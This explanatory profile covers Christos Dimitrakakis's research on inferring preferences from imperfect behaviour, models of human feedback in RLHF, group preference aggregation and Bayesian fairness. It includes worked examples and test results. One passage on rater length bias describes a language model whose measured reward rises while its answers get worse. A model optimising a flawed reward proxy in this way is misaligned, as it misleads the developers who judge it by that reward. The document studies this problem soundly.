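# Christos Dimitrakakis on preference learning, fairness and human feedback for AI alignment

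## Who is Christos Dimitrakakis, and what has he said about AI alignment?

Christos Dimitrakakis is a computer scientist at the University of Neuchâtel in Switzerland. He studies how machines should make decisions under uncertainty, including uncertainty about what people want. AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act on human intentions and values, faces the same uncertainty, because people rarely state their wishes completely and often act against them. His research covers inferring preferences from behaviour, ranking options for groups who disagree, fairness, privacy, and reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards which actions to take. His only known public text specifically about alignment is the description of a workshop that he and six colleagues organised in 2024. His other work relevant to alignment is in technical papers, most of them with co-authors.

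### Career

Dimitrakakis is Greek and was born in 1975. He took a bachelor's degree in electronic systems engineering at Manchester (1993–1997) and a master's in telecommunications and information systems at Essex (1997–1998). After freelance programming and military service, he developed software for the chip maker Atmel in Patras. In 2001 he joined IDIAP, a research institute in Martigny, Switzerland, and in 2003 he began a doctorate at EPFL, the Swiss federal institute of technology in Lausanne.

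In his doctoral thesis, *Ensembles for sequence learning* (2006), Dimitrakakis objected that many learning methods settle on a single hypothesis and ignore the chance that another is correct. He proposed keeping an ensemble of alternative hypotheses instead. Half of the thesis applied this idea to speech recognition, and the other half applied it to reinforcement learning, where the learner knows neither its environment nor the rewards in advance. His reinforcement learning methods did about as well as the best of the time on a few simple tasks. In the acknowledgments, he credits Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, with the encouragement that led him to start the doctorate.

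He later worked at Chalmers University of Technology in Gothenburg, Sweden, and at the University of Oslo. Chalmers' staff page lists him as a senior researcher in data science and AI. The University of Oslo lists his interests as differential privacy, reinforcement learning, and artificial intelligence and society. These affiliations overlapped with his move back to Switzerland, as an earlier version of his homepage shows his group divided among Neuchâtel, Chalmers and Oslo. By autumn 2022 he was teaching fairness and privacy in machine learning at Neuchâtel, where the university's computer science institute, IIUN, lists him as full professor for data science.

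His research broadened to include differential privacy in 2012, and fairness and human-AI interaction in 2016. Differential privacy guarantees that changing one person's data barely changes the probability of any output. His Swiss research grant is titled "Fair AI in Heterogeneous Societies".

### A helper in a maze

A small example introduces most of the vocabulary his papers share. A robot holding a parcel stands at a junction in a maze. Its owner wants the parcel in either the kitchen, three steps to the left, or the workshop, three steps to the right, but the robot does not know which.

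A *Markov decision process* models such a task step by step. It has states (here, the squares where the robot can stand), actions (a step left or right), environment dynamics and rewards. The environment dynamics are the probabilities that an action in one state leads to each possible next state. For example, every step might succeed on a dry floor, while on a wet floor the robot might slip and stay where it is one time in ten. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on what happened earlier.

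The *reward function* gives each situation or action a number for how much someone wants it. Suppose that delivery to the right room is worth 10, delivery to the wrong room is worth 0, each step subtracts 1, and the task ends at either door. A *policy* specifies which action to take, or the probability of each action, in each situation. If the owner wants the kitchen, the policy "always go left" earns 10 − 3 = 7, the most possible, while "always go right" earns −3. *Regret* is the value lost compared with the best possible policy, so going right has a regret of 10.

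The robot could compute the best policy at once if it knew the reward function, but it has only probabilities. Its *prior*, the probabilities it assigns before seeing any evidence, is one half for each room. Whichever room it goes to, it has an even chance of being wrong, and its expected regret is 5.

Now the owner walks off and turns left at a junction where the left branch leads to the kitchen. Assume that people take the turning towards their goal four times in five. Bayes' rule, which weighs each hypothesis by how well it predicted the evidence, then gives the *posterior*, the probability after seeing the data:

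P(kitchen | left turn) = (0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8

The robot's expected regret from heading for the kitchen has fallen from 5 to 2. A second left turn of the same kind would raise the probability of the kitchen to about 0.94 and lower the expected regret to about 0.6.

The robot has just done *inverse reinforcement learning*, which means working out the reward function behind observed behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with rewards and learns behaviour from them. The owner is the *demonstrator*, the person or program whose behaviour the learner observes.

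One number in the calculation did not come from watching the owner. The figure of four in five is an assumption about how people behave, and the posterior depends on it. Researchers often obtain such figures by treating the demonstrator as *Boltzmann-rational*, meaning that the demonstrator chooses better actions more often, but not always. If turning left is worth v(left) to the owner and turning right v(right), the probability of a left turn is

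e^(β·v(left)) / (e^(β·v(left)) + e^(β·v(right)))

The parameter β sets how reliably the demonstrator chooses well. At β = 0 the owner turns at random, and as β grows, mistakes become very rare when the difference in value is large. If the two turnings differ in value by 10, a β of about 0.14 makes the owner choose the better one four times in five, as in the example.

*Reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF) trains a model with a reward learned from people's judgements of its outputs. Developers of a language model typically show people two answers to the same request and ask which is better. They fit a reward function r to the choices, usually by assuming that a person prefers answer A to answer B with probability

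1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

This is the Boltzmann formula again, for two options with β set to 1. If the rewards are equal, the split is even, and if A's reward is higher by 1, A is preferred about 73% of the time. The developers then train the language model, which is now the policy, to produce answers with high reward, usually with a penalty for drifting far from the original model.

### The 2024 workshop on models of human feedback

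A one-day workshop in Vienna on 26 July 2024 was about the assumption behind the four in five and its counterpart in RLHF. It was part of the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's main conferences. In the workshop's description in the conference programme, *Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment*, Kleine Buening, Sikchi and colleagues argue that current approaches mostly rely on "highly questionable assumptions" about what human feedback means. They add that the alignment literature has mostly neglected the role of these assumptions.

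Seven people signed the programme as organisers: Thomas Kleine Buening of the Alan Turing Institute, Dimitrakakis, Scott Niekum of the University of Massachusetts Amherst, Constantin Rothkopf of TU Darmstadt, Aadirupa Saha of Apple, Harshit Sikchi of the University of Texas at Austin and Lirong Xia of Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute. Kleine Buening had been Dimitrakakis's doctoral student in Oslo, working on human-AI collaboration. The text is the joint work of all seven, and no sentence in it is attributed to Dimitrakakis alone.

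The workshop organisers wanted help from outside machine learning, and their description named behavioural psychology, economics and computational social choice, which uses the tools of computer science to study voting and other collective decisions. In the call for papers (*CfP*), Sikchi (2024) added operations research and cognitive science, and asked contributors how to model human feedback, how to learn from people who differ, and how to keep a system aligned when its model of people is wrong. The invited speakers were Ariel Procaccia of Harvard, Dylan Hadfield-Menell of MIT, Tracy Liu of Tsinghua University and David Lindner of Google DeepMind. The panellists were Daniele Calandriello of Google DeepMind, Adam Gleave of the safety research organisation FAR AI, Rin Metcalf Susa of Apple and David Krueger of Cambridge.

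The organisers list three of the assumptions on the workshop's page, ICML (2024): humans act rationally, their feedback is unbiased, and they all give similar feedback and hold similar opinions. They name RLHF and learning from demonstrations as methods that depend on such assumptions, but they do not work through the consequences. The maze and the preference formula make that possible.

RLHF's assumption that people are rational usually allows for some error. The formula assumes that people make mistakes often when two answers are nearly equal in value, and rarely when one is far better. But a rater with half a minute to compare a correct mathematical proof with a subtly broken one may do little better than chance, even though the difference matters a great deal. The fitted reward function then gives the two proofs almost the same score, and adding more raters who are equally rushed will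 not correct it. This is a problem of effort in decision-making, which Sikchi's call listed among its topics.

Overestimating people's reliability also causes problems in the maze. Suppose the robot assumes that its owner takes the right turning 99 times in 100, when the true figure is still four in five. After one left turn, it gives the kitchen a probability of 0.99 and expects a regret of 0.1 from going there, when the true expected regret is 2. It therefore has little reason to wait for a second turn or to ask.

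Kleine Buening and colleagues also mention rationality in forming beliefs, which is separate from rationality in choice. An owner who wrongly believes the kitchen is on the right will turn right to reach it, and the robot will infer that the owner wants the workshop. In RLHF, a rater with a false belief may prefer the answer that repeats it. The rater wants a true answer and chooses sensibly given that belief, but the training data record a preference for the falsehood.

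Bias is worse than random error because more data does not reduce it. Suppose a short answer is really worth 1 and a long one 0.5. Without bias, about 62% of comparisons favour the short answer. If raters unwittingly give the long answer a bonus of 1 for its length, they treat it as worth 1.5, and about 62% of comparisons favour the long answer instead. With a million comparisons, developers would estimate that wrong figure very precisely. The language model would then learn to write longer answers, and its measured reward would rise as its answers got worse. Developers cannot separate the bonus from real value using the comparisons alone; they need some outside knowledge of how raters err.

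The assumption of similar opinions fails differently, because here every reported preference can be honest and accurate. If 60% of people firmly prefer answer A and 40% firmly prefer answer B, one reward function fitted to all of them gives A an advantage of about 0.4, because that gap predicts a 60% win rate. The result would be the same if everyone mildly preferred A and picked it six times in ten. Unless the data show who made which comparison, the two populations look identical on this pair of answers, even though they call for different treatment. Training that pursues the fitted reward without restraint will produce A every time, which suits the second population well enough but fails 40% of the first. In the maze, if six of a robot's ten owners want the kitchen and four want the workshop, the robot has an average regret of 4 if it always goes left. It could avoid all of that regret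 by learning each owner's wish separately.

The organisers' case is strongest on the assumptions themselves. People clearly err, have biases and disagree, and the arithmetic above shows that each of these can leave a learner confidently wrong. The organisers' claim that the research community leaves these assumptions "mostly unchallenged" is harder to assess, because the workshop description is short and cites no survey of the literature. Their list of topics includes bounded rationality (the study of how people decide with limited time and attention) and preference aggregation, so they clearly knew of fields that had long examined such assumptions. Their complaint is that little of that work had reached alignment.

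A second edition followed in Vancouver on 18 July 2025. In *2nd Workshop on Models of Human Feedback for AI Alignment (MoFA)*, Martin Urcelay, Carroll and colleagues called for "more realistic models of human feedback" and extended the workshop's scope to feedback from AI systems. Dimitrakakis was not among the six organisers listed for 2025, and Kleine Buening was the only one of the original seven who was. The new organisers kept the 2024 overview on their page, ICML (2025), including the sentence about unchallenged assumptions. By then that sentence fitted the programme less well, at least on differing opinions. Natasha Jaques of the University of Washington gave an invited talk on personalisation and pluralistic alignment (fitting AI systems to people with different values), and several posters proposed ways to learn a separate reward for each user.

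### Statements of his own

There is no known interview, talk, post or signed letter in which Dimitrakakis gives his own views on AI risk or governance. He does say that his research interests include situations in which the use of AI can lead to bad outcomes for society, and the design of mechanisms to reduce the harm. His group has also studied how a machine can work with a human whose preferences it does not know, or whose beliefs differ from its own.

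## How can a machine infer what a person wants from imperfect behaviour?

A learner that watches someone make mistakes has to work out both what the person wants and how reliably they act on it. In *Preference elicitation and inverse reinforcement learning* (2011), Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis set out a way to estimate the two together. They treated inverse reinforcement learning as a form of preference elicitation, the older statistical problem of finding out what someone prefers, and how strongly, from their choices.

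### Estimating goals and errors together

The model starts with a prior over reward functions. For each reward function, it adds a prior over the policies that a person with those wishes might follow, which encodes assumptions about the person's mistakes. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis assumed a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator, as in the parcel example, and took the value of an action to be its expected total reward if the person acts optimally from then on. The reliability parameter β has its own prior, so the learner estimates it from the same data as the rewards.

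Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior over reward functions and values of β. There are too many reward functions to check one by one, so the method samples them. It proposes a reward function and a β from the priors, works out the policy they imply, and calculates how probable the observed actions would be under that policy. The proposal replaces the current candidate if it makes the actions more probable, and replaces it half the time if it makes them half as probable. Over thousands of rounds, the method visits each candidate roughly in proportion to its posterior probability.

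Suppose a person's goal is equally likely to be on the left or the right. Each step towards it is worth 1 and each step away is worth 0. The person goes left, left, right. With β = 1, people step towards their goal 73% of the time. The three choices have probability 0.73 × 0.73 × 0.27 if the goal is on the left and 0.27 × 0.27 × 0.73 if it is on the right, so the posterior probability of "left" is 0.73. With β = 3, people step towards their goal 95% of the time, and the posterior is 0.95.

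If the goal is on the left, a learner that always goes left earns 1 per step, while a demonstrator with β = 1 averages 0.73. The learner can outdo the person it learned from because it pursues the same goal without the mistakes. After three choices, the posterior is only 0.73, so the learner's expected reward is also 0.73 per step, no better than the demonstrator's. After four lefts and one right, the posterior is 0.95, and the learner's expected reward is higher than the demonstrator's.

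As with the parcel robot, overestimating the person's reliability makes the learner too confident. If it assumes β = 3 when the true value is 1, it puts its chance of being wrong at 5% instead of 27%. A prior over β reduces this overconfidence. If values of 1 and 3 are equally likely at first, the single step to the right is evidence of unreliability and raises the probability that β is 1 to 0.81. The posterior probability of "left" is then 0.77.

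### Tests with simulated demonstrators

Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis tested the method on random decision processes and on random grid mazes in which a move succeeded 70% of the time. They averaged the results over 100 runs and compared the method with three earlier ones: a linear program that looks for rewards under which the demonstrator's actions outperform the alternatives by the widest margin, a simpler Bayesian method, and a game-theoretic method that guards against the worst case.

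The basic sampler's policies outperformed the demonstrator on the demonstrator's true rewards in every setting, even when the demonstrator was close to optimal. A variant that also estimated which rewards the demonstrator had received was less consistent. The three competing methods did not improve on the demonstrator on average, and in many cases they did much worse.

The simulated demonstrators, however, chose their actions by the same Boltzmann formula that the learner assumed. The experiments show that the method can infer what someone wants despite errors of this kind, but not how well it would work for a person who puts things off or repeats the same mistake every time.

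The 2011 method also needs to know the environment dynamics. Tossou and Dimitrakakis (2013), in *Probabilistic inverse reinforcement learning in unknown environments*, kept the Boltzmann formula but removed that requirement by estimating the values of actions directly from the demonstrations. In domains that included blackjack, their algorithms were competitive with methods that did use the dynamics.

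### Changing the situation the person faces

Even flawless behaviour can fit more than one reward function. Someone who always walks to the nearest café might like or dislike the one behind it. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this experimental unidentifiability, and a learner can reduce it by watching the same person in other environments. No observation can reveal the scale or zero point of the rewards, because doubling them all or adding 5 to each changes no decision, but Amin and Singh regard this ambiguity as superficial.

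*Interactive Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Cooperative Games* (Kleine Büning, George and Dimitrakakis, 2022) studies a learner that can change the person's situation by acting in it. (Kleine Büning is the Kleine Buening of the 2024 workshop.) In the paper's example, a person walks through a maze towards a target only they know, while the learner unlocks doors. In each episode, the learner first commits to a policy for the doors, and the person sees it and responds. This policy effectively determines the maze, so the learner can choose mazes in which the person's route will reveal more about the target.

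Their Theorem 2 assumes that the person responds optimally and that the learner's policies can produce any environment dynamics. The learner then has a policy that creates a single environment in which only the true reward function, up to scale and shift, can explain the person's response. The exception is constant rewards, which fit any behaviour.

An example with three rooms shows how the proof works. Suppose the worst room is worth 0 to the person, the middle one 0.3 and the best 1. The learner arranges the dynamics so that one action leads to the middle room for certain, and another leads to the best room with a 30% chance and the worst with a 70% chance. The person is indifferent between the two actions. If the person takes the sure room at one spot and the gamble at another, the middle room must be worth exactly 0.3. One more choice shows which of the other two rooms is better.

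To set those odds, the learner would already have to know the figure of 0.3. The proof builds the environment from the true reward function, so a learner that does not know this function can use the theorem to check a guess. If the learner guesses 0.5 and offers even odds, the person takes the gamble both times, which shows that the true value is lower. Repeatedly halving the range would soon bring the learner close to 0.3. Amin and Singh had already proved that a learner free to choose the dynamics needs only a logarithmic number of environments, also assuming optimal behaviour. That assumption is important because the construction in Theorem 2 leaves the person exactly indifferent in every state but one, and a Boltzmann-rational person would choose uniformly at random wherever they were indifferent.

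Kleine Büning and colleagues call the assumption about dynamics very strong, and their practical algorithm doesn't rely on it. After each episode, the algorithm picks a reward function that fits all the responses so far, commits to the best policy for it, and discards any reward functions that the next response contradicts. They tested it in Maze-Maker, a 7 × 7 grid with three hidden rewards worth 1, 2 and 3, where the learner can unlock exactly two doors at a time. Within a few episodes, its regret fell well below that of a standard method that used the partner's response to only one policy. In a harder version, the partner was Boltzmann-rational and the learner observed only the paths taken. More paths through the same maze helped somewhat, but paths through new mazes helped much more. The results are averages over five runs for the first version and ten for the second, all with simulated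 partners.

### Choosing the most informative environment

Kleine Buening, Villin and Dimitrakakis (2024), in *Environment Design for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the choice of environment into an explicit calculation. The learner no longer acts alongside the person. It alters the setting between demonstrations, for example by moving obstacles, according to the rule

max over environments T of [ min over policies π of the expected regret of π in T ]

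For each environment, the learner finds the policy that does best on average under its current beliefs about the rewards. It then requests a demonstration in the environment whose policy has the highest expected regret.

In the left-or-right example, suppose the posterior for "left" is 0.73. At an open junction, the best policy is to go left, and its expected regret is 0.27 per step. If a wall leaves only one way to go, every policy does equally well and the regret is zero. The rule selects the open junction, where the person's choice will be informative. For the same reason, it avoids unsolvable mazes and doesn't use demonstrations to learn details of the reward function that would never affect a decision.

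The researchers first tried a maze with three goals and strips of lava. The learner could rearrange the obstacles and saw two demonstrations in each of three mazes. It located all three goals and most of the lava. In a fixed maze, the demonstrator kept visiting the nearest goal, so the learner never found the others. The learner also failed to find all the goals in randomly generated mazes, some of which blocked the demonstrator completely.

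Larger tests used a continuous maze and three simulated bodies that learn to move: Hopper, HalfCheetah and Swimmer. Each method was given 50 demonstrations. The researchers then trained new policies on the inferred rewards and scored them in environments that were not used for the demonstrations, with altered walls, gravity or body features. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches the expert. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

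| Task | Chosen environments | Random environments | One environment | Copying actions, no reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous maze | 71 ± 2 | 53 ± 12 | 52 ± 7 | 22 ± 0 |
| Hopper | 52 ± 4 | 56 ± 4 | 34 ± 4 | −6 ± 1 |
| HalfCheetah | 35 ± 13 | 40 ± 11 | 16 ± 7 | −14 ± 1 |
| Swimmer | 69 ± 12 | 53 ± 5 | 44 ± 8 | 130 ± 1 |

Choosing several environments beat using one by 18 to 25 points on every task. The advantage over random selection is less certain. It was large in the maze and on Swimmer, but the standard errors there reached 12 points, and random selection scored slightly higher on Hopper and HalfCheetah. On Swimmer, plain imitation beat every method that inferred a reward, because the copied movements kept working when gravity and body features changed. Inferring a reward helps when a new environment calls for different actions.

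*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) extends the approach by having a teacher, instead of the learner, choose both the feedback and the environments.

### Can behaviour separate preferences from mistakes?

All these methods assume in advance what form people's errors take. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that some such assumption is unavoidable. They describe a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, plus a planner, which turns those wants into actions, well or badly. For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would produce that behaviour from that reward function, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function. Whatever policy the learner adopts, its regret under some reward function is at least half the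 largest possible.

Armstrong and Mindermann show that preferring simple explanations of a person's behaviour does not help identify what the person wants, although their argument depends on what counts as a reasonable language for measuring simplicity. Some of the simplest explanations are absurd, such as that the person only wants to perform exactly the actions they performed. And for every sensible explanation there is another of about the same complexity, in which the person wants the opposite and reliably chooses the worst option by their own standards.

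In the left-or-right example, someone with β = −1 who wants to go right steps left 73% of the time, exactly like someone with β = 1 who wants to go left. If the learner gave these two values of β equal prior probability, its posterior for "left" would still be one half after a million steps. Rothkopf and Dimitrakakis avoid this problem because their prior allows only positive values of β, which is an assumption about people that no data could have supplied.

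New environments cannot rule out the mirror image either, since it predicts the same behaviour as the original in every environment, but they can expose more ordinary errors. If someone turns left out of habit, moving the goal to the right will reveal the habit, provided the learner's model allows for habits. A learner that allows only Boltzmann errors would have to explain the habit as a low β or a strange reward function.

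The objection is weaker than it looks as an argument against inferring preferences at all. To rule out the possibility that people want the opposite of what they pursue, the learner need only assume that they are better than chance at getting what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann accept such "normative assumptions", and they observe that people must share some, because people often agree about who is acting irrationally. It is harder to choose between two plausible explanations. A smoker who buys cigarettes every day may want to smoke, or may want to stop and keep failing, and a machine that acts on the wrong explanation does harm.

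### When the error model is wrong

The damage done by a wrong model of human error depends on what the learner needs to know. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) proves that a learner that assumes perfect behaviour is not robust to any departure from that assumption, whereas a learner that assumes the Boltzmann model still finds a reward function with the right optimal policies under many departures from it. But *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) found that very mild errors in the model of behaviour can produce very large errors in the inferred rewards.

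The left-or-right example shows how both can hold. If people step towards their goal more than half the time, a learner with the wrong positive β will still find the correct side eventually. But it may misjudge how much the goal is worth. Behaviour depends only on β multiplied by the difference in value, so a learner that assumes β is 3 when it is really 1 will conclude that the goal is worth a third of its real value. If a toll of 0.5 later appears on the left path, the learner will avoid that path, although the person would have paid. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two ways to reduce such errors: building more knowledge of human behaviour into the model by hand, or learning a model of behaviour from data.

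People may also still be learning what they like. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) studied what an observer can infer from the behaviour of such people. If the observer assumes only that the person's average regret shrinks towards zero, it can learn which action is best, but no method is guaranteed to learn how much better it is. If the observer makes the stronger assumption that the person settles into Boltzmann-rational behaviour with a known β, it can also recover the sizes of the rewards, apart from their zero point.

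RLHF has the same difficulty with comparisons. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) lets β vary between comparisons because some differences are easier to notice than others. Suppose answer A is better than B, and B is better than C, but only the difference between B and C is easy to notice. In 100 comparisons of each pair, A beats B 60 times and C 60 times, while B beats C 88 times. The majority is right for every pair, but B has 128 wins in total and A has 120, so the standard reward model ranks B first. More votes in the same proportions would not correct this.

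Xing also examined about 15,000 human votes between language models on Chatbot Arena and found that a single score per model could not account for them. The misfit was small and could have come from pooling different people and questions rather than from uneven attention. In a separate experiment, 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The sensitivity of their choices to the same difference varied sixfold between people. Response times fell from 2.2 seconds for ties to 1.4 seconds for the largest differences. Timing may therefore help distinguish a close call from a difference that people failed to notice, which votes alone cannot do.

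Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, tried to correct for bias directly. They trained language models on simulated feedback that favoured the biased answer three times in four. With a fixed β, the trained model gave the correct answer 1.8% of the time, compared with 42.4% before training. When most choices favour the wrong answer, no positive β can make a model learn to prefer the right one. They then had another language model judge how likely each choice was to reflect a bias and lowered β for the suspect choices, which raised accuracy to 67.6%.

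That improvement relied on information from outside the feedback. The researchers calibrated the judge with 20 labelled examples of each bias and tuned the method on questions with known answers. For the 21 biases that the judge recognised more than 85% of the time, accuracy rose by over 80 percentage points compared with a fixed β. For the four where it was right less than 55% of the time, accuracy rose by at most one point.

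## How should a system treat people who differ or disagree?

A system that serves several people can sometimes give each of them what they want, but at other times it has to make one decision for everyone or choose some people over others. Dimitrakakis has worked on all three problems, starting by extending his inference method from one demonstrator to many.

### Learning several people's goals at once

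The robot with ten owners did badly by treating them all alike, but a learner that studies each person separately may have too little data on any of them. In *Bayesian multitask inverse reinforcement learning*, Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf (2011) give each demonstrator a separate reward function but assume that all the reward functions come from one population. The learner estimates what that population is like, so what it learns about the first nineteen people becomes part of its prior for the twentieth.

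Suppose the parcel robot has watched many owners and estimates that 90% of them want the kitchen. A new owner turns right, towards the workshop. As before, people take the turning towards their goal four times in five. A robot that knew nothing about other owners would now give the kitchen a probability of 0.2. With the population as its prior, the robot gets

P(kitchen | right turn) = (0.9 × 0.2) / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.69

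and still heads for the kitchen. A second right turn would lower the probability to 0.36 and send it to the workshop. The shared prior stops the robot from overreacting to a single mistake, but it has a cost for people with unusual wishes, who must give more evidence before the robot serves them correctly.

The algorithm guesses a population and draws from it a reward function and a reliability parameter β for each demonstrator. A guess gets more weight if it makes all the demonstrations probable. Dimitrakakis and Rothkopf considered the Boltzmann formula "rather awkward and hard to justify" and also offered a version without it. That version estimates each person's policy from the data and favours reward functions under which the policy has low regret, but it still needs a prior over how much regret people's policies tend to have.

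In one simulation, the learner received a single 50-step demonstration of each of 20 goals. The multitask method lost less value than the 2011 method for a single reward function, which did better than the demonstrators. As the number of goals grew, the multitask method improved and the single-reward method slowly got worse. However, the researchers drew the simulated goals from the kind of population that the multitask method assumes, so the results don't show how it would perform on a different population, such as a public split into two hostile camps.

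### Ranking options by vote

A system that knows each person's goals still needs a way to make decisions that everyone must share, such as which of three parks a city should renovate first. One method is the Kemeny ranking, which orders the options so that voters disagree, on average, with the order of as few pairs as possible. If one option would beat every other in a head-to-head majority vote, the Kemeny ranking puts it first.

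In *Eliciting Kemeny Rankings*, George and Dimitrakakis (2023) worked out how to approximate this ranking without asking every voter about every pair. Randomly chosen voters say which of two options they prefer, and the method uses their answers to estimate the majority for each pair and compute the ranking that best fits the estimates.

Near-ties make the order unreliable. Suppose 51% of voters rank the parks A, B, C and 49% rank them C, B, A. Every pair splits 51–49, so the Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, with a disagreement score of 3 × 0.49 = 1.47. If sampling error makes all three majorities look like 49–51, the method returns C, B, A. This reverses the order completely but raises the true score only to 3 × 0.51 = 1.53. George and Dimitrakakis proved that a complete reversal can happen even when only one voter is left out. They therefore guarantee a score close to the best possible rather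 than the correct order. That is enough for the average voter, but it does little for people who live near park A, which has dropped from first to last.

For k options, a tolerated error of ρ in the score and a failure probability of δ, the number of answers needed for each pair is

t = ½ × (k(k − 1)/ρ)² × ln(k(k − 1)/δ)

With three options, a tolerated error of 0.3 and 95% confidence, this is ½ × 20² × ln 120, which rounds up to 958 answers per pair. Each share is then accurate to within 5 percentage points, so the errors add up to at most 6 × 0.05 = 0.3. Halving the tolerated error would quadruple the number of answers. In a town of 1,000 voters where nobody answers the same question twice, 490 answers per pair would be enough.

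If voters rank options consistently, the method can ask fewer questions. Anyone who ranks C above A must also rank C above B or B above A. So if at most 10% of voters prefer C to B and at most 20% prefer B to A, then at most 30% can prefer C to A. The method can calculate this limit before asking anyone about that pair.

George and Dimitrakakis tested several ways of choosing the next question, using ten simulated voters and up to nine options. When voters could face the same question repeatedly, strategies that looked one question ahead often kept asking about the same few pairs. With four options, only the two simplest strategies reached the target error within the theoretical limit of 6,576 answers. When no voter answered a question twice, the adaptive strategies needed fewer answers than asking about all pairs equally often. These electorates were so small that, with four options, there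 were only 60 different questions, and asking each one once would have given the exact ranking. Reducing the number of questions through sampling matters in large populations, which the experiments did not include.

### Whose preferences does a reward model follow?

RLHF also combines the preferences of many people, but its developers may not realise that they have chosen a voting rule. When every pair of answers gets equally many comparisons, the standard reward model ranks answers by their total wins. This rule is the Borda count, and it can produce a different ranking from Kemeny's.

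Suppose 60 of 100 raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. If every rater compares every pair, the results are:

| Answer | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60 | 60 | 120 |
| B | 40 | – | 100 | 140 |
| C | 40 | 0 | – | 40 |

The Kemeny ranking is A, B, C, because a majority prefers A to each alternative. The reward model puts B first, and its fitted rewards predict that 58% of raters prefer B to A, when only 40% do. No single set of rewards can match all three results.

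Either A or B could reasonably win. Most people like A best, but 40% like it least, while nobody ranks B below second. The developers have to decide whether a majority's first choice should beat a compromise, because the rater data can't settle that question. If they don't decide, the standard formula determines the result.

George and Dimitrakakis did not apply their method to language models, and it would not extend easily to open-ended text. Ten options make 45 pairs. If the tolerated error is a tenth of the maximum score, as in the parks example, the formula requires 1,500 answers per pair, or 67,500 in total. Computing an exact Kemeny ranking is also NP-hard, so no known method is fast for every long list. A vote is more practical when there are few options, such as when developers must choose between several written rules for answering questions on a disputed subject.

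Under Kemeny's rule, the same majority can win every decision a system makes. In *Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits*, Caiata, Blair and Larson (2026) instead give every participant equal decision-making power, which also makes the outcomes proportional. (In a bandit problem, a learner repeatedly picks from several options and sees only the results of its picks.) In their experiments, methods that pursued only fair outcomes sacrificed participants' equal say in decisions. One simple way to share power equally is to let a randomly chosen rater decide each time. In the example, the system would then give answer A 60% of the time and answer B 40% of the time. Such a lottery makes sense for matters of taste, but less so if A is true and B is false.

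### Fairness when the facts are uncertain

Decisions about people, such as admissions or bail, depend on facts as well as preferences, and the decision-maker rarely knows those facts for certain. Dimitrakakis, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Bayesian Fairness*, studied this problem using a condition called balance: among people with the same true outcome, decisions do not depend on group membership. For example, qualified applicants from two groups should have the same chance of admission. The decision-maker chooses a policy to maximise

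(1 − λ) × expected utility − λ × expected unfairness

where unfairness is the distance from balance and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how much fairness counts.

Dimitrakakis and colleagues compute a policy's expected unfairness by measuring its unfairness in each model of the world that might be true, then averaging the results, weighted by each model's posterior probability. A simpler approach is to merge the possible models into one average model and measure unfairness there, but this can hide a serious problem.

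Suppose a college admits everyone who holds a certain certificate and no one else. In one model, 80% of qualified applicants in group A hold it and 20% in group B. In a second, equally likely model, the figures are reversed. The gap between the groups is 60 points whichever model is correct, but the policy looks fair if the college averages the models, because the average is 50% in both groups. Averaging the unfairness under each model instead gives 60 points, so the college has a reason to rely less on the certificate. If it admitted holders with probability p and other applicants with probability q, the gap would be 60 × |p − q| points.

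Setting p equal to q removes the gap, but the college then admits applicants at random. Dimitrakakis and colleagues show in their Theorem 1 that a policy that ignores all the evidence always satisfies balance, and that it may be the only policy that does so in every model. This can happen even when each model has a better policy that is also balanced. Suppose every applicant holds certificate X, certificate Y or neither. In one model, X is equally common in both groups but Y is not, so the college can favour holders of X without creating a gap. In another model, only Y is equally common, so no policy that uses either certificate is balanced in both models.

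For this reason, the researchers trade unfairness against utility instead of requiring perfect balance. The weight λ matters a great deal, because a high enough value leads back to the lottery. In their framework, the decision-maker chooses λ.

Balance also conflicts with another reasonable standard, calibration, which requires that outcomes not depend on group among people who receive the same decision. Suppose 50 of 100 applicants in group A are qualified, but only 20 of 100 in group B. A policy that admits 80% of the qualified and 20% of the unqualified in each group is balanced. It admits 40 qualified and 10 unqualified people from A, and 16 of each from B. So 80% of the students admitted from A are qualified, compared with 50% from B. Dimitrakakis and colleagues prove that no policy can meet both standards except in special cases, such as perfect prediction or equal rates of qualification.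 They chose balance because it is always achievable under uncertainty, whereas calibration may not be. But even a lottery can achieve balance, so this is a weak reason to choose it as a standard of fairness, and the college's teachers might well care more about calibration.

Theorem 2 covers what happens as data accumulate. Suppose the posterior gives a probability of at least 1 − δ to models whose relevant probabilities are all within ε of the truth. With two groups, two decisions and two outcomes, a policy with measured unfairness α then has a true unfairness of at most

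α + 16(ε + δ)

This holds for both ways of measuring unfairness, so the choice between them matters most when data are scarce. The guarantee is loose until the posterior is very precise. If ε and δ are both 0.01, it allows an extra 0.32, or up to a 32-point gap among qualified applicants when the groups are equal in size.

The researchers tested both approaches on COMPAS, a set of records on American defendants. They used six attributes relating to age and previous convictions to predict who would reoffend within two years, and treated race and sex as the sensitive attributes. They trained on 6,000 records and evaluated on 1,214. The approaches did equally well when only accuracy counted, but averaging over models gave a better combination of accuracy and balance when fairness counted too, using just 16 models sampled from the posterior.

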